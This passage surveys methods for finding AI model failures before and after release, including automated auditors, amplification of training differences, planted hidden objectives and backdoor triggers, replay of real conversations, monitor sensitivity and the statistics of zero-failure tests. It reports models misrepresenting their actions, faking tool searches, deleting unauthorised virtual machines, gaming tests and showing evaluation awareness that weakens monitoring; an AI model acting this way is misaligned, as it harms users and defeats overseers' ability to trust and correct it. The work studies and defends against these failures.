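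To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed versions of Claude to show ten different quirks. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the unmodified model. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as common in the unmodified model. In another experiment, the result depended on which model acted out the scenarios. For a quirk that made the model increasingly peppy as a conversation continued, GPT-5 produced a gap of only one point between the quirky and normal versions, compared with about six points for other models. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

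Graders' scores also vary. When Anthropic had the same model grade Petri transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other graders did.

The simulations can also look artificial. Petri's auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Such signs can lead to evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, rewrote the old ones, and introduced a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. On Claude models, the rewriting and the classifier together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, but Anthropic measured only awareness that the models stated. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, so some models overlooked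 them. A lower rate of misbehaviour in the new version could therefore mean that the model did not notice the opportunities.

The revised audit still found notable failures. Grok 4 often took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the auditor asked.

Anthropic has since tried to replace more of the simulation with real components. In May 2026, it released a third version of Petri and passed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). An add-on called Dish tests a model with the system prompt and surrounding software used in actual products. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* lists support for three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Replaying real conversations goes further still, because researchers don't have to invent the situations.

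### Exaggerating what training changed

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that tests written by people can only cover risks people have already thought of. It proposes comparing a new model with an older one and examining the differences. Programmers review software updates in much the same way, by reading the changed lines instead of the whole program.

A rare difference is still hard to see. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath propose exaggerating it. A model's next-token probabilities come from scores called logits. Aranguri and McGrath take the scores from before and after a stage of training and combine them:

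logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before).

The software draws the next token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Each token's probability becomes proportional to p_after × (p_after/p_before)^α. If training raised the probability of some harmful word from one in a million to one in 10,000, a factor of 100, then amplification with α = 1 multiplies it by roughly another 100, to about one in 100. With α = 0.3, the factor is only about 4, but the effect can build up over the many tokens of an answer.

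Their main example is a mild form of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on medical advice, 5% of it bad. They then asked it an unrelated question from a user who had had enough of her husband. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, one in 30 was harmful, and some of these answers suggested getting a gun. Across different proportions of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

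The method can also give early warning during training. The researchers tested OLMo 2 1B on a request to write something hurtful. Before a stage of reinforcement learning, the model refused in all 50,000 samples, but by the end of the stage it complied about once in 100. After 5% of the training, ordinary sampling still produced only refusals in 50,000 samples, while the amplified model complied once in 25. A third experiment used a model deliberately trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared. When the trigger was absent, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from one in 5,000 to one in 50, so a tester could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger.

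Goodfire warns that amplification helps to detect a behaviour but overestimates how often it occurs. In the OLMo experiment, the amplified rate was one in 25, while the final rate was one in 100. Estimating the true rate requires other methods, such as the one Pernice and Aranguri built on a related idea. A high α can also make the answers incoherent.

The tester needs the earlier model, some prompts, and somebody or something that can recognise a problem in the exaggerated answers. In all three experiments, the researchers already knew which behaviour to count. A flaw that the earlier model had to the same degree does not show up in the difference between the two models. The method seems well suited to cases like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which testers sensed a slight change but had no measure of it. However, two of the three experiments used models with only about a billion parameters,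 and Goodfire describes the results as preliminary.

Testers can compare models without access to their internal scores. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved method based on a language model did about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder, and typically found more abstract differences. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that looks for behavioural differences between two models and then checks them. The agent can find differences that no researcher specified, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

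### Planted flaws

If a search finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the search was poor. One way to tell is to plant a flaw and see whether testers who don't know what it is can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of the four teams asked to investigate found the objective. Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an automated investigator, which also found it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an example in which the investigator examined a model's internal activity, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to it.

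One flawed model is a small sample, and human teams cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 flawed models and used an automated auditor. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

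The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with inputs written by a helper model | 58.0% |
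| Simulated user messages, with inputs written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with inputs written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model made the difference because it wrote many varied inputs at once. Without it, the auditor often did not use the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the auditor never used it.

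Some tools made the results worse. Steering towards honesty led targets to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on them. When the auditor read summaries of Petri transcripts, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and many of its questions tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help the auditor detect models that deferred to users who were wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. But it detected models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without. A team that chose its tool by the overall score would miss such differences.

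The auditor also missed one planted behaviour despite having evidence of it. The model would cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder picked up activity related to programming competitions, but the auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and coding.

How the models were trained mattered as much as which tool the auditor used. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models.

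Testers could use such figures to estimate how many natural flaws remain, much as software engineers have long done with planted bugs, but the estimate depends on how easy natural flaws are to find compared with planted ones. For example, a search might find 58% of the planted flaws and 20 natural ones. If natural flaws are just as easy to find, there are about 20 ÷ 0.58, or 34, in total, and 14 remain undiscovered. If they are only half as easy to find, the total is about 69, and 49 remain.

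Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations, whereas natural flaws may be more spread out. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that the behavioural effects of fine-tuning are concentrated in the change to a model's parameters, so testers can isolate planted behaviour by keeping only the dominant direction of that change. A team of independent researchers reported in a comment on *Your model organisms might be fried* that many public models with planted flaws also leak their training data, which can reveal the flaw.

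On the other hand, an auditor might find some natural flaws more easily than the planted ones, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide their behaviour and many natural flaws are not hidden. The sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, flattered anyone who talked to it.

The auditor in these tests also knew there was something to find, unlike a developer examining a new model. Researchers could describe all 14 behaviours well enough to train them into a model. A high success rate on them is therefore only indirect evidence about failures nobody has imagined.

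## Can replaying real conversations show how a model will fail before release?

A developer that has already released a model can use the many conversations people had with it as realistic test cases for the next one. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation, in which a model awaiting release writes new answers to a sample of those conversations. Testers still need a way to recognise failures in the answers.

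### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues start with a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They cut off each conversation after the sampled message and have the candidate model write the next reply. If someone had planned a trip with GPT-5.2 over four messages and then asked about visas, GPT-5.4 would see the whole exchange, including GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and write only the answer about visas.

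An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the developers' list. The developers add any that matter to the list, write a grader for each category and freeze the graders so that nobody can adjust them later to suit the results. The share of replies each grader flags becomes the forecast for its category. If the grader for hateful content flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 replies in real use.

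After release, the developers run the same graders on the new model's real replies. They check whether the list missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate rose or fell as expected, and how close the forecasts were to the actual rates. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage depends mainly on replaying enough conversations and using an audit sensitive enough to detect the failures in them.

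The researchers tried the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. Of the 20 categories, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine include inventing facts and claiming to have finished a task without doing so. GPT-5 supplied conversations for replay, and the researchers made 20 forecasts for each of the three later models, 60 in all. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome and reconstructed the other 40 afterwards.

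The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and all use through Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or other companies' software. A failure that occurs only when a user uploads a document, for example, could not have appeared in it.

### How close the forecasts came

The 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale, which treats a forecast of 10 when the true rate is 20 as being as wrong as a forecast of 100 when the true rate is 200. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

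On the figures that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the measured rates, but repeating GPT-5.2's rates does almost as well, at about 0.87. The measured rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies, and across such a range anyone who knows which failures are common and which are rare can make forecasts that correlate well.

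The simulation did better at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, an older set of tests made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among changes of at least 1.5 times in categories that both methods cover, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they found no failures in any model and so gave no direction. That is a real weakness, but without those three cases the gap is modest, with the simulation right in 9 of 10 and the older tests in 7.

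Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast for GPT-5.4, which is that every rate stays the same as in the last model. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the later result. If the graders flag K of N replies and the forecast was p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66, far from the usual threshold of 0.05). Common failures carry the most weight in this average. The simulation gained most on lying about tools, where it foresaw that the rate would roughly triple. It lost about as much on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127.2 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 322.3.

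Replay estimates were closer than the old rates to the rates after release in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The comparison partly guarantees this pattern, because using the old rates as a forecast assumes no change, which is a poor assumption where rates changed and a good one where they hardly did. Before release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change.

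Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates. They later found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts. One was GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, entered as 74 instead of 267.7.

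| Version of the analysis | Simulation against the last model's rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Forecasts of 20 April, after release | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

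Only the forecasts of 6 March could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say that the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline. Its designers did not intend it to measure rates, and the researchers had only three earlier models for working out how its scores translate into rates.

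The larger errors also tended to be underestimates, which make a model look safer than it is. No forecast for GPT-5.4 was too high by more than a factor of about 1.5, but nine were too low by more than that. These include encouraging emotional dependence (10.6 forecast, 32.1 measured) and extremism (1.3 forecast, 4.6 measured). A developer who used these forecasts to decide on a release would need to allow for rates several times higher.

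### The calculator hacking case

Calculator hacking, the fake web searches that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1, is both the method's best success and its worst miss. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT conversations with these four models. OpenAI reports that no other misaligned behaviour in the study was as frequent as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.1.

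When the researchers later had GPT-5.1 answer conversations from GPT-5, the automated audit detected calculator hacking, in which the model pretends to search in order to do arithmetic. The old conversations did not need to contain an example, because ordinary requests were enough to bring out the behaviour in the new model. Someone inventing test scenarios would have had to imagine the behaviour first. OpenAI could therefore have caught it before releasing GPT-5.1 if it had run this audit then.

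The measured rate of the behaviour in GPT-5.2 was 11.0 per 100,000 replies. The forecast of 1.7 for GPT-5.4 implied a fall of about 85%, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. By then the behaviour was already known and had a grader. A developer who trusted the forecast would have believed the problem was almost gone. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

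OpenAI has continued to use the simulation. In July 2026, it reported in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which describes the model's tests and risks, that the simulation showed no calculator hacking and no new kinds of misalignment. This result is only mildly reassuring after the earlier miss, although OpenAI had changed the simulation considerably since then. Those changes also prevented a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use.

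### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the test environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. If r(5.4 → 5.2) is the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, and r(5.4) is its rate in real use, then

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

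The left-hand bracket is the error from using old conversations, since the model and the test environment stay the same. The right-hand bracket is the error from the test environment, since the conversations come from the same period and only the environment differs. These errors can cancel. For example, if the old conversations double a rate and the test environment halves it, the forecast looks perfect.

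For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the real product. OpenAI has since changed this software. Their explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, which consists of using a tool, because small differences in how the tool works could change how often the model uses it.

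OpenAI considers this good news, since engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. But the repairs are incomplete. When the company ran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations for the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, the environment and chance together still produced a median error of 1.5 times. OpenAI also says in the GPT-5.5 system card that removing identifying details from conversations to protect users' privacy may cause its grader to report fabricated facts where there are none.

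Rates also drift while a model is in use. In a typical category, they varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during these periods. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Whether the model can tell

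OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has affected the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should contain few of the usual clues that a model is being tested, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2.

In the first of three measures, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. In the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. The third was "metagaming", which covers any reasoning about the oversight process.

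| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Capability tests | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

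Replay did much better than traditional tests by these figures, but they come from an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. In a real forecast, an older model would have written those replies, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own.

Hiding the test from the model also does not help graders that rely on its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to conceal their intentions, and there are signs that reasoning is becoming less legible. According to OpenAI, monitors can infer less about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour than they could about GPT-5.6 Sol's. Transformer, a news site, quoted the testing organisation Apollo as saying in September 2026 that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment,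 because the model so often showed evaluation awareness. Replay could help with evaluation awareness, but the grader for fabricated facts has little evidence to use if a model no longer writes down that it is making something up.

### Inventing the tools' answers

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a long coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Developers can rarely reconstruct every file and outside service as it was during the original conversation. They also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to predict.

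Williams and colleagues use another language model to write the responses that the tools would probably have given. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave this simulator the original session, so that an identical request could get an identical answer. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool requests and responses, and read-only access to network services. The simulator could run a command on the copy of the code if the command needed nothing from outside it.

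They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In OpenAI's later test, with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the agent and the judge, the judge chose the simulated ending 42% of the time, so simulated endings were still convincing but easier to distinguish from real ones.

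The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the new model would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI later saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use, though it describes the absolute rates as low. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them.

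OpenAI reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but a monitor would also raise fewer flags if it could infer less from the model's reasoning. It is hard to separate these two explanations using the number of flags alone.

Replaying employees' coding sessions shows how an agent handles the work those employees gave it, but such sessions would be unlikely to include the conditions that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

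### Public conversations for outside auditors

To test how well the method works for outsiders without access to private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their anonymised chats published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each responded to 100,000 of these conversations.

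The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is only modestly better than guessing.

A companion study by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covers more models and gives a better idea of how far off forecasts can be. It found that 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying public conversations from WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the behaviour. An outside auditor with early access to the model could therefore have found this behaviour too.

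WildChat is much less useful for predicting how agents will fail. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. In the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, the average prediction error was about 37 times as large as in the others, though a few extreme misses could account for much of that. Calculator hacking is one of the six, so its close match for GPT-5.1 doesn't show that predictions are accurate for the rest.

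Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by category, and Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one might expect when the answer leaves out doubts that appear in the reasoning.

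Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Anthropic's Petri, and the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is odd because WildChat consists of everyday chat, while Petri's scenarios are designed to draw out deception and sabotage. One possible explanation is that models that behave badly in small matters also do so in large ones. Another is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as poor instruction following, which would make it a poor guide to rare and serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right.

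### Clues in users' reactions

Deployment simulation stops after one reply, so testers don't see what the user would have done next and can miss failures that only become visible later. For example, one user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro to delete whole rows and gave no warning. The user ran it and reported that it had deleted everything. A grader who saw only the reply might well have passed it as reasonable.

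*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to search for unlisted failures after release. Without being told which failures to expect, language models read past conversations and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused this, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. Finally, they group similar cases.

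Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. Users complained openly about some of the failures. For example, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another case, it ended nearly every message with the same offer of further help. Each offer was harmless alone, and the fault was visible only across eight consecutive replies. A grader that labels only the final reply, as in the deployment simulation study, would probably miss this.

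As a check, Sheahan compared the results for several models and found differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. The method also worked better with more capable judges. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 detected more of the real problems than o3 or o1.

A worsening mood is still a weak signal. Suppose it occurs in one conversation in ten, and those conversations contain violations twice as often as the rest. Only about 18% of the conversations with violations would show it. The method is also likely to miss failures that users enjoy. For example, many of the conversations affected by the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably have shown no decline in mood.

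### What replay can miss

The only evidence that a replay audit notices new kinds of failure comes from one behaviour, calculator hacking. It was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. Williams and colleagues themselves call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

OpenAI ran a more direct test on a different monitor, which checks its internal coding agents. The company removed a known category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and ran it again on real cases of that category. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and at the time people mainly reviewed cases that it rated 3 or 4. With its full instructions, it had rated 97.6% of real severity-3 transcripts correctly. With the category missing, it still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases at least a 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3.

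So the monitor usually detected that something was wrong but rated it too low, and more than half of these cases would not have reached a human reviewer. OpenAI says it is building further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings. The test may also overstate how well the monitor works, because people had already found and described every category that OpenAI removed. A truly new failure could be harder to recognise.

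Old conversations also reflect what people asked of an old model. If a new model can control a computer or work for days without supervision, users will give it tasks that they never tried with its predecessor, and no sample of earlier chats will include them. Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide no evidence about large jumps in what a model can do. The sample may also contain attacks that people tried on the old model, but not the ones that adaptive adversaries will devise after studying the new one.

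Replaying conversations also misses very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure with a probability of one in ten million is 50 times rarer than that. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, but that would not help with a failure that no old conversation can trigger.

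## What does a test prove about the failures it did not find?

Suppose developers draw a million queries at random from real use, have a new model answer each one, and the grader flags nothing. They can calculate how high the model's failure rate would have to be to make this result implausible, but they can't conclude that the model never fails.

### The rule of three

If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance that n answers in a row are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

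(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the hypothetical assistant that answers a billion queries a day, a million test answers without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures a day.

| Clean answers in the test | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows | If the grader catches only half of all failures |
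|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million | 11.5 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 | 6 |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews several such sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 answers has a 73.1% chance of producing none on the 313 prompts of another set, StrongREJECT. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

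The 95% describes the method, not the particular model. If developers tested many models whose failure rates were just above the bound, about one in twenty would still show no failures.

### What counts as a trial

The rule requires independent draws from the deployment distribution, and a large number of answers can come from very few draws. Suppose the developers sample 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 queries, and the model always fails on one type of query, which makes up one in 10,000 queries in real use. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 queries is of this type. The developers could then report a million answers without a failure from a model that fails 100,000 times a day. If they count queries instead of answers, n is 1,000 and the rule gives a much weaker but correct bound of 0.3%.

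Readers often can't make this correction from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in AI developers' own documents. The trials in OpenAI's result are repeated attempts at one task, while those in Anthropic's are different tasks, each scored over 30 attempts. In Google's report on Gemini, a challenge counts as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. None of these numbers can be used directly as n in the rule of three. If a developer reports 0% without giving the number of trials or explaining how it rounded, readers can't even be sure that there were no failures.

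The bound depends on the grader as well as the sample size. If the grader catches a share s of all failures, it flags an answer with probability sp, and the bound becomes 3/(sn). With s = 0.5, the million clean answers give a bound of 6,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. Developers usually measure this share, the grader's sensitivity, on kinds of failure they already know. It may be much lower for other kinds, as it was for OpenAI's coding monitor when its instructions lacked a category. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, s is zero for that kind, and a test of any size gives no bound on it.

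### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. Passenger aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at exactly this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

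*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test such software. It assumes a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours on average. Engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for it to fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is very weak evidence about the failure rate.

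Some engineers had hoped to shorten the test by extrapolating from the improvement they saw as they removed bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program, whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

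Another idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions received a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can check for independence by testing very reliable programs, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. A developer who puts three filters around a language model and multiplies their miss rates is also assuming independence, but an unusual input that gets past one filter may well get past the others.

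The argument from time is weaker for language models, because developers can run thousands of copies in parallel and don't have to wait for an aircraft to fly. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could establish extreme reliability for a system that receives few inputs and takes little time to test. In their example, with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls to 16 days.

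To show with 95% confidence that the invented assistant fails less than once a day, its developers would need three billion answers without a failure. That is three days of its normal traffic, so a large company could probably afford the computing. It would also need three billion independent queries that represent future use, and a grader that misses almost no failures. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) made a similar point about ordinary software. Fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt was about the testing software and the "test oracle", which decides whether an output is correct, as the grader does for a language model.

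### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses nothing but the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with those results. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, they find that after a failure-free period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without failure is

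t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next thousand will also be free of failures. The formula works almost exactly the same way if we count queries instead of hours. After a million queries without a failure, the invented assistant has an even chance of failing within the next million, which arrive in less than a minute and a half. Its chance of getting through the first day without a failure is about 0.1%.

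An observer who wants much more confidence than the test supports must therefore get it from another source. In one of their examples, an engineer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets this target, the engineer practically has to believe that it does before the test begins.

A developer's record with earlier products may justify the belief that a new product will meet its target. If all n earlier products met the target and the new one is of the same kind, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will also meet the target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the new product still has a one in ten chance of missing the target. They consider even this estimate optimistic, because engineers have no good measure of how similar two programs are. The similarity of two language models is at least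 as hard to measure.

Prior evidence helps most if it supports the belief that a certain failure cannot happen at all. The reasoning starts from a simple identity, which *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses to connect careful development with reliability:

P(failure) = P(failure if a fault exists) × P(a fault exists).

Suppose the developers are justifiably 90% sure, before any testing, that the assistant has no fault of the relevant kind, and then they see a million clean answers. Even on the most pessimistic assumption about how often a faulty assistant would fail, they can be about 90% confident in a clean first day, compared with 0.1% for the observer who started from ignorance. Their confidence hardly drops for a clean year, because a system without the fault won't fail this way however long it runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections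 of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes this floor for software in general. Over a very long future, the most cautious estimate of the chance of no failures falls to the probability that the software is fault-free, or to zero if the test has already produced a failure.

So the approach suits failures that have never occurred and that the design seems to rule out. An assistant with no connection to an email system can't send an email, whatever text it produces, and its developers can have good reason to be 90% or even 99% sure that the connection is absent. Such confidence that a model won't deceive seems hard to justify, because a deceptive answer is just another sequence of tokens and testers have already seen deceptive answers from many models.

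Developers might also want to count the clean record of an older model in favour of a new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines this for self-driving cars. Fatality-free miles driven by the old version reduce the number that the new version has to drive, provided there is good reason to believe that the new version is no less safe. But when the old version's record becomes extremely long, the calculation gives more and more weight to the small initial doubt about that belief, and the new version then needs many more miles of its own. With language models, the belief that the new version is no less safe can be wrong for a particular failure, as it was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

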